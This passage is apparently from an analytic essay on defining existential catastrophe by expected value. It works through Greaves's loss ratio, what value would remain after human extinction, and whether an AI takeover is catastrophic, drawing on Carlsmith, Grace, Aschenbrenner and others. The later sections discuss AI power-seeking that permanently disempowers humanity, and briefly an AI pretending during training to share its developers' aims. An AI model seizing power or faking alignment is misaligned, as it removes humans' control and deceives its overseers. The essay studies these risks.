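The left side is the expected value that C destroys. The expression in brackets on the right is the expected value that painless extinction would destroy, which Greaves calls the expected value of the future of humanity. The threshold α is the fraction that counts as a large loss, such as 0.9 or 0.5. Dividing one loss by the other gives a single number, the loss ratio:

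loss ratio of C = (E[V] − E[V after C]) ÷ (E[V] − E[V after X]).

As long as extinction is bad, C is an existential catastrophe if its loss ratio exceeds α. Painless extinction has a loss ratio of 1 by definition.

The comparison with extinction solves a problem in the 2015 wording, which is that a "fraction of expected value" depends on what else the total includes. Suppose a takeover lowers the expected value from 50 to 15, a loss of 70 percent. Now suppose a distant alien civilisation adds 950 units whatever happens on Earth. The total then falls from 1,000 to 965, a loss of 3.5 percent, although the takeover is just as bad. The loss ratio does not change, because the 950 units cancel out in each subtraction. For the same reason, the formula does not need a natural zero point for value. The formula still includes whatever humanity's survival would mean for animals and other beings.

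Because X is immediate and painless, real extinctions can have loss ratios slightly different from 1. A pandemic that kills everyone also causes great suffering, which raises the ratio. The ratio is lower for an extinction 500 years from now, because there is time for some good lives first. If another species might have built a civilisation after us, an event that sterilises the Earth (case 2) has a higher ratio than a pandemic that kills only humans (case 1).

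### Takeovers that cost less or more than extinction

To illustrate how the formula treats takeovers, suppose the expected value of the future is 50 units, and 10 would remain after painless extinction because a replacement civilisation might use the resources humans leave behind. Extinction then destroys 40 units.

| Event | Expected value left | Value destroyed | Loss ratio | Catastrophe at α = 0.5? | Catastrophe at α = 0.9? |
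|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | 10 | 40 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover: AIs build a fairly good civilisation | 35 | 15 | 0.375 | No | No |
| Takeover: AIs build a poor civilisation | 15 | 35 | 0.875 | Yes | No |
| Takeover: AIs create almost nothing of value | 5 | 45 | 1.125 | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover: AIs create great suffering | −30 | 80 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

A takeover is an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 0.5 if it leaves less than 30 units, and at 0.9 if it leaves less than 14. The takeover that leaves 15 narrowly fails to qualify at 0.9, although it destroys more than twice as much value as the one that leaves 35.

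A takeover can have a ratio above 1 without creating any suffering. The AIs in the fourth row leave less value than extinction would, because they occupy the space that a replacement civilisation might have used. The ratio depends on what one expects to follow extinction. If extinction left nothing of value, it would destroy 50 units, and the ratio for the same takeover would fall from 1.125 to 0.9, which no longer exceeds the stricter threshold.

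The formula also compares a takeover with the future humanity can expect, which may be much worse than a good one. Case 5, in which AIs build a civilisation with far less well-being than a good human-led future, could correspond to either the second or third row. If humanity was likely to do badly anyway, a takeover that leads to even a mediocre AI civilisation loses little expected value.

### Causing a catastrophe and learning of one

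The words "after C" in the formula can mean two things, and Greaves separates them with a case she calls "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the dictators have powerful AI that makes their rule permanent, and only their inner circle knows this. Let D be the event of everyone else finding out. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and D is merely people learning of it.

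One way to calculate the value after D is to condition on it, which means updating the probabilities as if one had just learned that D is true. Suppose that people think the regime has a 10 percent chance of being permanent. The future is worth 5 units if it is permanent, 100 if it is not, and nothing after extinction. Their expected value is

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.5.

If finding out raises the probability of permanence to 99 percent, the expected value becomes

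0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95.

The loss ratio of D is therefore 84.55 ÷ 90.5, or about 0.93. The discovery counts as an existential catastrophe even at the strict threshold, although it did no damage.

The other method, counterfactual imaging, considers what would happen if D occurred, with everything before D held fixed. It moves the probability of each possible world in which people do not find out to the worlds that would have resulted if they had. For example, probability from a world where the regime is weak moves to one where the regime is still weak but people come across misleading evidence that it is permanent. Imaging on D leaves the probability of permanence at 10 percent and the expected value at 90.5, so D has a loss ratio of 0.

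Decision theorists draw the same distinction when they evaluate choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where one toss landing heads is evidence that the next will too but does not cause it to. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a visible 1,000 dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Conditioning favours taking one box, since that choice is strong evidence that the million is there, while imaging favours taking both, since the choice cannot change what is in the box. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, but the verdict from imaging is easier to accept in the lock-in case.

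Greaves doubts that the wrong verdict on D would do much practical harm, because people could hardly make the bad discovery less likely without also becoming less likely to learn good news about the regime. A commenter on the report by Cotton-Barratt and Ord was more worried, arguing that on such a view people should keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. If an investigation revealed that AI systems already had irreversible control, the investigation would count as a catastrophe under conditioning, whereas under imaging only the takeover would.

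In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith raises a related worry that if the definition uses subjective probabilities, learning that the universe is much smaller than people thought could be an existential catastrophe. Imaging deals with this case too, because the news does not shrink the universe. But imaging does not provide the standard of judgement Carlsmith also wants, under which the probabilities would reflect what someone would conclude after, say, six months of thought, rather than what they believe now.

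Cotton-Barratt and Ord tried to exclude bad news by specifying objective probabilities, but didn't say where these come from. Greaves develops one possibility, the chances given by theories of large-scale events. In this sense, a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if the underlying physics is deterministic, and President Kennedy could put the chance of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". In "Secret lock-in", the chance that the regime is permanent is close to 1 from the start, whatever anyone believes, so the takeover is the catastrophe and the discovery changes nothing. But there are many such theories, from biology to social science, and it is unclear which to use. Greaves leans towards combining imaging with evidential probabilities, which are those that the evaluator's total evidence supports.

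Under her preferred version, whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on how it is described. Suppose that the future was worth 100 units before a dictatorship took over, that a permanent dictatorship would reduce this to 5, and that the evidence gave any new regime only a 10 percent chance of lasting. The description "a dictatorship takes over" then lowers the expected value to 90.5, a loss of less than 10 percent, while "a permanent dictatorship takes over" lowers it to 5. Similarly, an AI takeover defined as lasting control is permanent by definition, but "AI systems seize power" does not imply permanence and might fall below the threshold if people had good reason to expect that they could win power back.

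### How expecting a takeover shrinks the loss

The formula measures each loss as a drop from the current expected value, which already reflects the risk of a takeover. The more likely a takeover is, the smaller the drop when it happens. Greaves makes the same point without numbers or any mention of AI takeover, arguing that a bad outcome that is already almost certain is close to being the status quo, so its arrival does not count as an existential catastrophe.

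The following calculation is not Greaves's own, but it applies her formula. Suppose that only two futures are possible, a good one worth 100 and a takeover that leaves 15, and that painless extinction would leave 10. If the probability of takeover is p, then

E[V] = 100 × (1 − p) + 15 × p.

| Probability of takeover | Expected value now | Takeover destroys | Extinction would destroy | Loss ratio |
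|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5 | 76.5 | 81.5 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 57.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 23.5 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 0.63 |
| 99% | 15.85 | 0.85 | 5.85 | 0.15 |

In every row, the takeover leaves 15 units and the good future is worth 100. But the takeover is an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 0.9 only if its probability was below about 47 percent, and at a threshold of 0.5 only if it was below about 94 percent. Two people who agree on what each future is worth can therefore disagree about whether a takeover would be an existential catastrophe, because one of them thought it was more likely. Greaves accepts that the verdict is relative to an evaluator and a time, but it is strange that the people most convinced a takeover is coming would have the least basis for calling it an existential catastrophe.

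Takeover still matters, because avoiding it becomes a eucatastrophe. At 90 percent, avoiding it would raise the expected value from 23.5 to 100, a gain almost six times as large as the loss from extinction at that point. Prevention is also no less worthwhile. Lowering the probability of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.85 units in every row, since it moves that much probability from a future worth 15 to one worth 100. The loss ratio measures how far an event falls short of expectations, not how much it is worth to prevent.

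*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines a "grand challenge" as a development where decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 percent of a fixed range. The range runs from immediate painless extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly morally motivated and works together for the best outcome. If that best outcome is worth 160 units, the range in the example is 150 units long. Because the range is fixed, lowering the probability of takeover by one percentage point is worth the same share of it, about 0.57 percent, whether the probability started at 50 percent or 90 percent. The concept applies to decisions, though, and does not define which events are catastrophes.

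If the probability of a takeover is already 100 percent, its loss ratio is zero. Greaves discusses this as the problem of old catastrophes. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known it since. The evidence available in 2023 already includes the takeover, so relative to that evidence it destroys no expected value. Greaves suggests using the probabilities from just before the event, so that it *was* an existential catastrophe when it happened. This works for a sudden takeover, but it is less clear how to treat gradual disempowerment, where the probability might rise slowly over decades and no single step would cause a large drop in expected value.

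### When extinction is a poor benchmark

Greaves acknowledges that her definition assumes early extinction to be enormously bad. Most longtermists agree, but this is controversial. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, surveys the doubts. Derek Parfit, a founder of modern population ethics, leaned towards thinking that the future would be worth having, but wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good. David Benatar holds that it would be better if there were no more people at all. Todd May argues that humans torment so many animals that extinction might be morally desirable. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, suggests that only a few theorists consider human extinction good. Still, a definition that gives absurd results on those theorists' views is useless in a discussion with them.

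The formula gives absurd results if extinction would raise the expected value of the future. Suppose that value is 50 and extinction would leave 60, because animals would be better off. Extinction then "destroys" −10 units, and at α = 0.5 an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than −5. An event that changes nothing destroys 0, so it counts as a catastrophe, and so does an event that raises the expected value to 54. A takeover that leaves only 15 units has a loss ratio of 35 ÷ −10, or −3.5, which has no sensible interpretation. If extinction were exactly neutral, the loss ratio would be undefined, and the slightest harm would meet the formula's condition.

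Some suffering-focused views lead to this result. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* discusses a position that Mogensen examined in another paper, on which no amount of well-being can make up for suffering beyond a certain depth. Mogensen regards the view's apparent support for human extinction as its greatest drawback. Someone who holds this view could still fear a takeover that multiplies suffering (case 6) more than anything else, so we couldn't infer how bad they consider case 6 from how bad they consider extinction.

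Person-affecting views raise a different difficulty. *A non identity dilemma for person affecting views* notes wide agreement that the interests of people alive today give some reason to reduce the risk of extinction. On a view that counts only existing people, the formula still works, but it measures losses against the value of the rest of their lives rather than the value of a vast future. Suppose the rest of their lives is worth 10 units and painless extinction would leave 0. A takeover after which they live comfortably leaves 9 and has a loss ratio of 0.1. A takeover after which their lives are not worth living leaves −10 and has a ratio of 2. A ratio near 1 therefore means a loss about as bad as the early, painless death of everyone alive.

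People who do not think extinction is very bad need another benchmark, and according to Greaves the right one depends on why they hold that view. If their reason is that humans harm animals, she suggests counting only the value of human lives in the benchmark. The range used by MacAskill and Moorhouse might also work. In the example where extinction leaves 60, a best possible civilisation worth 160 gives a range of 100 units, and the takeover that leaves 15 is a loss equal to 35 percent of that range. The range fails as a benchmark only for someone who thinks even the best possible civilisation is no better than extinction, as Benatar seems to.

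### Whether lost potential comes to the same thing

Greaves argues persuasively that defining potential as expected value works better, but her definition is weaker as a description of what people mean by the word. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "potential" in the sense she rejects, to mean what remains possible. They write that under a stable totalitarian regime with a small chance of revolution, humanity would have kept its potential but lost most of its expected value. The two definitions also give different results when a takeover was already likely. In the two-future example, a takeover lowers the value of the best available future from 100 to 15, whether its probability had been 10 percent or 99 percent. As a fraction of the loss from extinction, the loss measured by the best future is therefore 85 ÷ 90, or 0.94, in every row of the table. The same fraction measured by expected value falls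 from 0.94 to 0.15 as the prior probability of takeover rises. Someone can say without contradiction that a takeover would destroy humanity's potential and that it will almost certainly happen, but the two claims are incompatible under Greaves's definition.

She could reply that the speaker should compare the takeover with what people expected at an earlier time, as with old catastrophes. That would restore the verdict, but only because the outlook was better then. So the equivalence is best understood as a proposal to change how people use the word "catastrophe". The new usage would treat small chances clearly, but the measured size of a loss would then depend on how likely the loss had become.

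### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

A definition based on expected value can treat an AI takeover and human extinction as unequal losses. It uses the size of each loss to decide whether the event is an existential catastrophe, but the resulting label does not show that size. At a threshold of 0.9, a takeover that leaves 13 units is an existential catastrophe and one that leaves 15 is not. Forethought asks why only drastic losses should matter once catastrophes without extinction count.

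Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem, since any threshold puts unequal losses on the same side. Reporting the loss ratio distinguishes them, but it compresses very different outcomes into one number. A takeover with a ratio of 1 would lose as much expected value as extinction, yet people might survive it, and preventing it would take different work. Sienicki and Sienicki reject any linear scale of damage and assign a separate probability to avoiding each of their endpoints.

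## What value would remain after human extinction

Greaves's formula measures every catastrophe against painless human extinction, so its results depend on how much value would remain after extinction. Tabarrok observes in *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* (2022) that most arguments for caring about existential risk implicitly assume a "morally empty universe" if humans do not survive. But if another Earth species or aliens built a replacement civilisation, much of the value might remain.

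### MacAskill's estimate

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, MacAskill puts numbers on this possibility. If humans die out and most other mammals survive, he thinks it more than 50 percent likely that another species will rebuild civilisation before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none does, or if all life on Earth dies, he gives a chance of around 50 percent that aliens will eventually settle this part of the universe. Taking both figures as exactly 50 percent, the probability that some civilisation replaces ours is

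1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

If the replacement civilisation is as good, on average, as one descended from humans, extinction destroys only a quarter of the future's expected value. Preventing extinction is then worth 75 percent less than if extinction left nothing.

The more value would remain after human extinction, the worse other catastrophes look by comparison. An event that lowers the future's value from 100 units to 60 has a loss ratio (its loss divided by the loss from extinction) of 0.4 if extinction would leave nothing, but 1.6 if extinction would leave 75.

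The calculation has three inputs: the probability s that another Earth species rebuilds civilisation, the probability a that aliens arrive if none does, and the value r of a replacement relative to a human-led future. The share of value that extinction destroys is

1 − r × [1 − (1 − s) × (1 − a)].

| Assumption | s | a | r | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0 | 0 | any | 100% |
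| MacAskill's 2025 figures, equal value | 50% | 50% | 1 | 25% |
| Replacement almost certain | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1% |
| Intelligence unlikely to evolve again | 5% | 50% | 1 | 47.5% |
| Both routes unlikely | 5% | 5% | 1 | 90% |
| Replacement half as good | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| Replacement a tenth as good | 50% | 50% | 0.1 | 92.5% |
| Replacement half as good again | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | −12.5% (a gain) |
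| Replacement somewhat worse than nothing | 50% | 50% | −0.2 | 115% |

The 90 percent figures come from a 2023 comment by MacAskill, quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. He offered them as a view someone could reasonably hold, and on that view preventing extinction loses 99 percent of its apparent value. The relative value r matters at least as much as the two probabilities. Even if a replacement were certain, extinction would destroy a share of 1 − r, so with a replacement a tenth as good the loss would be at least 90 percent. With MacAskill's 2025 probabilities, extinction becomes a gain once replacements are more than a third better than humans. He concludes that the case for preventing extinction requires believing both that civilisation is better than an empty universe and that the alternatives would not be much better than ours.

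The value of r has to reflect more than the new species' morals. The species would also have to survive its own wars, pandemics and AI systems. It would start perhaps hundreds of millions of years late, and by then the expansion of the universe would have carried some distant galaxies out of reach.

### Whether intelligence would evolve again

The main reason for doubt is an argument the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Intelligent life took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably end complex life here in roughly another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are separate processes, so it is odd that they take similar lengths of time. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter inferred that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. If so, most planets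 never produce it, and the few that do most likely produce it late.

He attributed the slowness to "hard" steps, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as essential steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. If there are n hard steps, the habitable time left after the last one should be about the planet's total habitable time divided by n + 1. A total of 5.5 billion years with 1 billion left implies four or five hard steps.

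Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, used the dates of four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction, and language and intelligence) to estimate how long each would typically take. They started from a prior that gave equal weight to every order of magnitude, and concluded that the typical times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Early dates cannot rule this out, because observers exist only where every step happened in time, however long the steps typically take.

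This is weaker evidence against MacAskill's figure than it first appears. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave complex cells, sexual reproduction and large-brained animals in place, including chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours only several million years ago. Evolution would have to repeat only the last transition. In the model that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use, each transition has a constant chance of happening per unit of time. If the average wait is w and the time left is T, the probability of success is

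1 − exp(−T ÷ w).

With a billion years left, the probability that other mammals give rise to a technological species is about 51 percent if the average wait is 1.4 billion years, about 10 percent if it is 10 billion, and 1 percent if it is 100 billion. MacAskill's estimate therefore requires an average wait of less than about 1.4 billion years.

Scientists disagree about whether human-level intelligence would evolve again after human extinction. Ernst Mayr argued that of the roughly 50 billion species that have lived on Earth, only one developed this kind of intelligence. Carl Sagan replied that many different paths might lead there, so the total probability could be high even if each path is very unlikely. Language is a possible bottleneck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that the human ability to combine words into nested structures without limit might almost never arise if it needed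 a particular combination of mutations that were useless on their own. Other researchers think language evolved gradually through natural selection, as eyes did perhaps 40 times.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) challenges Carter most directly. It argues that there may be no hard steps, because conditions on Earth explain why humans took so long to appear. The air has reliably held enough oxygen for humans for only about the last 9 percent of the planet's history, so we could not have appeared much earlier, however easily intelligence evolves. An event that happened only once is not necessarily improbable, since the first species to fill a niche may keep others out. Human-like intelligence may have arisen several times among our relatives, and our ancestors may then have driven the other lineages to extinction.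 If so, human extinction would remove the obstacle that has kept other species from evolving such intelligence.

Mills and colleagues propose testing the hard-steps model against the atmospheres of distant planets, and do not claim to have refuted it. If they are right, oxygen-rich air should be common on older Earth-like planets. For now, a figure above 50 percent is reasonable if close relatives of humans survive. But the evidence hardly constrains the average wait for the last step, because the only known example is humans, who had to evolve before they could ask the question.

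### Whether aliens would arrive

Hard early steps would make aliens rare, but there are so many planets that some aliens might still reach this region eventually. One of MacAskill's two sources for his estimate, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), models "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they control and do not die out unless another grabby civilisation displaces them. The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. If expanding civilisations will soon fill all available space, later species will have no room to evolve, so any species that evolves independently must do so early. In the model, when a new grabby civilisation appears, others already control on average between a third and a half of the universe.

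Nobody has seen such a civilisation. Hanson and colleagues infer that any that exist expand very fast, so they would arrive soon after their light. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a survey that found no obvious examples of galaxies whose starlight had largely become waste heat, as it might if a civilisation were using most of it. The paper also proposes that civilisations could expand quietly, in which case the survey is evidence only against those that use energy conspicuously.

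In reply to MacAskill's 2023 comment, Ord said he thought it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe that humans could ever affect. An analysis by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supports this view. According to an earlier estimate, humans are probably alone in the observable universe if the chance of intelligence arising on a habitable planet is below 1 in 10^24, and the analysis gives substantial probability to chances that low.

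Intelligent aliens also have to expand, not just exist. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) calculates how often expanding civilisations appear by multiplying the rate at which civilisations like ours appear by the chance that one expands. It also adopts the Self-Indication Assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers like oneself. This assumption tends to favour a universe with many civilisations. According to MacAskill's footnotes in Forethought's *better futures*, the collection that includes his essay, his other source for the 50 percent also relies on it. Philosophers dispute the assumption, and anyone who rejects it has reason to lower the estimate.

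A further difficulty is that both routes to replacement depend on how easily intelligence evolves. Suppose that it is either easy, with a 90 percent chance of replacement by each route, or hard, with a 10 percent chance by each, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. The overall chance for each route is 50 percent, but the probability that no replacement appears is

0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.41.

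If the replacements were equally good, extinction would then destroy 41 percent of the value, well above 25 percent. MacAskill correctly uses the chance of aliens given that no Earth species rebuilds. But a billion years without a successor would suggest that intelligence is hard to evolve, so this chance should be lower than the chance of aliens in general.

If intelligence evolves easily, the absence of visible aliens needs another explanation. One is the Great Filter, Hanson's term for whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. If the filter comes after the invention of technology, most civilisations that could replace humanity would destroy themselves or stay at home. But humans would face the same filter, so the value of their future would also fall, and extinction might destroy about the same proportion of value as before. Mills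 and colleagues point out that most scientists who search for alien signals do not find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky.

### Whether a replacement would be as good

MacAskill suggests that people who doubt anyone can predict long-term effects could treat an alien civilisation as equal to ours in expected value, because they think nobody can tell whether it would be better or worse. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* calls this the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis and collects arguments for and against it.

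Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, thinks that humans are probably more compassionate than a random replacement would be. He suggests that bonobos might do better than we have, but that chimpanzees or killer whales might do much worse. Settling space would presumably require cooperation, which might favour peaceful species, though Tomasik replies that authoritarian rule or loyalty within a group could also keep order. Anthony DiGiovanni cites factory farming and genocide as evidence against human exceptionalism, and the gradual extension of moral concern beyond the tribe as evidence for it. He adds that such arguments are unlikely to be robust, because our own species is the only known sample.

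Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue for preferring a human future because our descendants are more likely than aliens to share the values we would hold after careful reflection. Those values probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain, and future agents will have powerful means of shaping the world to their preferences. The argument doesn't depend on humans being kinder or on guesses about alien psychology, but it does require our descendants to act on their reflective values. It is also weaker if there are moral truths that any intelligent species would discover. Lukas Finnveden similarly argues that someone who thinks there are no such truths should value aliens less, unless goals converge for some other reason.

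Someone who thinks complete convergence (r = 1) and replacements that create nothing of value (r = 0) are equally likely should use an average r of 0.5. With MacAskill's probabilities, extinction then destroys 62.5 percent of the value, so preventing it is worth 37.5 percent less than it first seems. The 75 percent discount is close to the largest possible under his probabilities, unless replacements would be better than humans.

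### Extinctions that leave different chances

The pandemic that kills only humans (case 1) leaves both routes to replacement open, but after the event that sterilises the Earth (case 2), only aliens could replace humanity. Using MacAskill's figures and assuming that any replacements would be equally good, a future worth 100 units loses 25 in case 1 and 50 in case 2.

The twofold difference depends only on s, the chance that intelligence would evolve again after the pandemic. If replacements are as good as humans, sterilisation (case 2) destroys 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as much value as the pandemic (case 1), whatever the chance of aliens. Sterilisation is ten times as bad as the pandemic if s is 90 percent, and the two are almost equally bad if s is 5 percent.

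Many possible causes of extinction fall between these cases. An asteroid impact or a severe nuclear winter might kill most large animals along with humans, and intelligence would then take longer to evolve from the smaller animals that survived. If that reduced s to 20 percent, the loss would be 40 units. In another footnote in the Forethought collection, MacAskill warns that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also seriously threaten the planet's habitability. His figure of more than 50 percent therefore fits a disease that affects only humans better than it fits extinction in general. Extinction caused by an AI takeover might close both routes.

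## What value would remain after an AI takeover, and whether every takeover is a catastrophe

A pandemic that killed everyone would leave the Earth to whatever evolved or arrived later. After an AI takeover, a civilisation would probably exist from the start, so the long-run comparison is between one led by AIs and one led by humans.

Forethought argues that some longtermists have a reason to prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone, but no long-run reason to prevent an AI takeover. These longtermists believe that a future with civilisation is better than an empty one, but that nobody can predict or influence how good a civilisation will be. MacAskill suspects that most readers will judge an AI civilisation to be worse than a human one. But he sees no strong reason why people could make that judgement and yet have no view on whether American or Chinese dominance this century would lead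 to a better future. Someone might reply that human-led futures resemble one another far more than they resemble AI-led ones. He answers that human-led futures probably still differ dramatically in value. Even if they do, his answer doesn't settle how far a typical AI-led future would fall below a typical human-led one, and whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on that gap.

### The step from disempowerment to catastrophe

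Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* makes this judgement the last of six premises. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make and carry out plans and understand what gaining power would let them do. Each premise's probability below is conditional on the earlier premises being true, and the last column gives the running product.

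| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
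| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These numbers date from 2021, and by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Progress in AI since then is relevant mainly to the first five premises. The sixth premise is largely a judgement about value, and Carlsmith wrote that he had not thought about it very much. It lowers the total by only about 0.3 percentage points.

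*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the argument and also keeps catastrophe as a separate premise. Defenders of the earlier steps usually appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have a reason to seek power because it is useful for many goals. This may explain why AIs would take control, but it doesn't explain what they would do afterwards, so the catastrophe premise needs separate support.

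Someone could deny that an AI takeover would be a catastrophe if they expected the AIs to use their power well. They might expect this because they think all highly intelligent systems would converge on similar goals that are objectively right. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason, because if people built an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent would not lead it to discover that it ought to win. He finds it harder to assess whether powerful agents would converge on cooperation out of self-interest, but he thinks it is unwise to depend on this once AIs are much stronger than humans. He also briefly mentions that the AIs might be conscious, enjoy their lives or share some human aims.

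His premise covers only disempowerment that is both permanent and unintentional. He allows that sharing power with AIs, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may eventually be the right course, and that such AIs may have just claims to political rights. But he wants people to make that choice after they have had time to understand the alternatives. A voluntary handover and a seizure of power could in principle lead to the same civilisation, with the same value, but people who still have control can examine the AIs first, wait, or refuse.

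Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to review his argument, and twelve of their reviews appear in Carlsmith (2021), *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Nine reviewers gave a usable probability for the last premise alone, ranging from 50 to 98 percent with a median of 90. A tenth, an anonymous computer scientist, gave far less than 0.1 percent but may have misread the premise, according to the summary of the reviews. The other two gave no separate figure.

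Most of the reviewers' disagreement about the overall risk comes from the earlier premises, which concern whether AIs will ever disempower humanity. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65 percent and the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002 percent, yet both gave 98 percent to the last premise, that such disempowerment would be a catastrophe. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave it 80 percent. He thought it plausible that in some of these scenarios humans should have handed power to the AIs but did not.

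Someone can be confident that disempowerment would be a catastrophe and still expect a substantial share of the future's value to remain. Suppose that a human-led future is worth 100 units and that a catastrophe is a loss of more than half. Someone certain that the AIs' future would be worth 40 units would also be certain that a takeover would be a catastrophe, even though 40 percent of the value would remain. Someone who thought the AIs equally likely to produce a future worth 100 units or one worth nothing would give the last premise a probability of 50 percent and expect 50 units to remain. The reviewers gave probabilities for a yes-or-no question, so those probabilities cannot be used as estimates of how much value would remain.

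### Whether nearly human values would be good enough

The main argument that almost no value would remain after an AI takeover is that value is fragile. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts outlines this argument, before criticising it, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). On the standard view as she describes it, the futures that AIs with their own goals would aim for are probably "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". The AIs need not hate anyone, since they could share most human values and still lack an essential one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave the example of boredom. An AI that valued good experiences but saw nothing wrong with repetition might create the same perfect moment over and over.

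How much value is lost to such a gap depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a future has ten good features, each scored from 0 to 1. If its value is the average of the scores, a future that lacks one feature entirely but is otherwise perfect keeps 90 percent of the value. If its value is the product of the scores, that future is worth nothing. The fragility argument requires a rule closer to the product than to the average.

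Grace objects that examples like boredom show only that value is lost when one of its parts is removed completely, which implies little about small errors. She compares values to faces. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a machine-learning system trained on many photographs almost never does. She suspects that the argument made more sense when people imagined writing human values down by hand. In the illustration above, an AI that scored 0.99 on every feature would keep about 90 percent of the value even if the scores multiply. An AI that scored 0.9 on every feature would keep only about 35 percent. Whether errors are tolerable therefore depends on their size, and Grace says that nobody knows how small they would need to be.

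She adds that human values vary. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, so rule by an AI whose values fall within the human range need not be worse, in expectation, than rule by other humans. If rule by such an AI would still lose most of the value, then one should worry about other people's values as well as about AI. But she concedes that an AI might only pretend during training to share its developers' aims. Its values could then be arbitrarily far from human ones, and her reassurance would not apply.

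### Which AIs would manage to take over

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thinks the AIs that seized power would have better values than the average AI. This is one of his two reasons for giving Carlsmith's last premise only 50 percent, the lowest of the nine usable figures. He argues that people would fight an AI with plainly terrible goals and would probably win, so most successful takeovers would involve slightly misaligned AIs that people did not mind enough to stop. He imagines an AI that maximises economic output, properly understood, but neglects opera. In his view, the typical result would be more like losing to a political party one dislikes than like being conquered by the Nazis.

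His other reason is that the AIs might have better values than people do. Evolution is a crude process, yet it produced beings with a sophisticated morality, and he sees no reason why training an AI could not do the same.

Carlsmith replied to both points in the same document. In most of the scenarios he has in mind, people would want to prevent their disempowerment but could not. He also fears goals that are unrelated to what people care about, even if they are not evil. He gives the example of many powerful, unconscious AIs that each maximise clicks on a different website. They compete and hold one another in check, so no single AI rules the world, but humans have lost control and the outcome is bad by human standards. He doubts that training an AI to maximise clicks would give it anything like human morality. He also thinks that the right values for people to pursue depend closely on what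 people happen to care about, so a misaligned AI is unlikely to find better ones.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reaches the opposite conclusion to Aschenbrenner's. He considers a successful takeover strong evidence that the developers failed to create the kind of AI they wanted, so he expects AIs that take over to be worse than AIs in general.

An invented example shows how much this disagreement matters. Suppose AIs are equally likely to have values close to ours or far from ours, and that their future would be worth 80 units if their values were close and 5 if they were far.

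- If people let half of the close AIs take over but stop nine tenths of the distant ones, five sixths of successful takeovers involve close values. The expected residual value is then 67.5.
- If half of the distant AIs take over but only a tenth of the close ones ever try, five sixths of successful takeovers involve distant values. The expected residual value is then 17.5.

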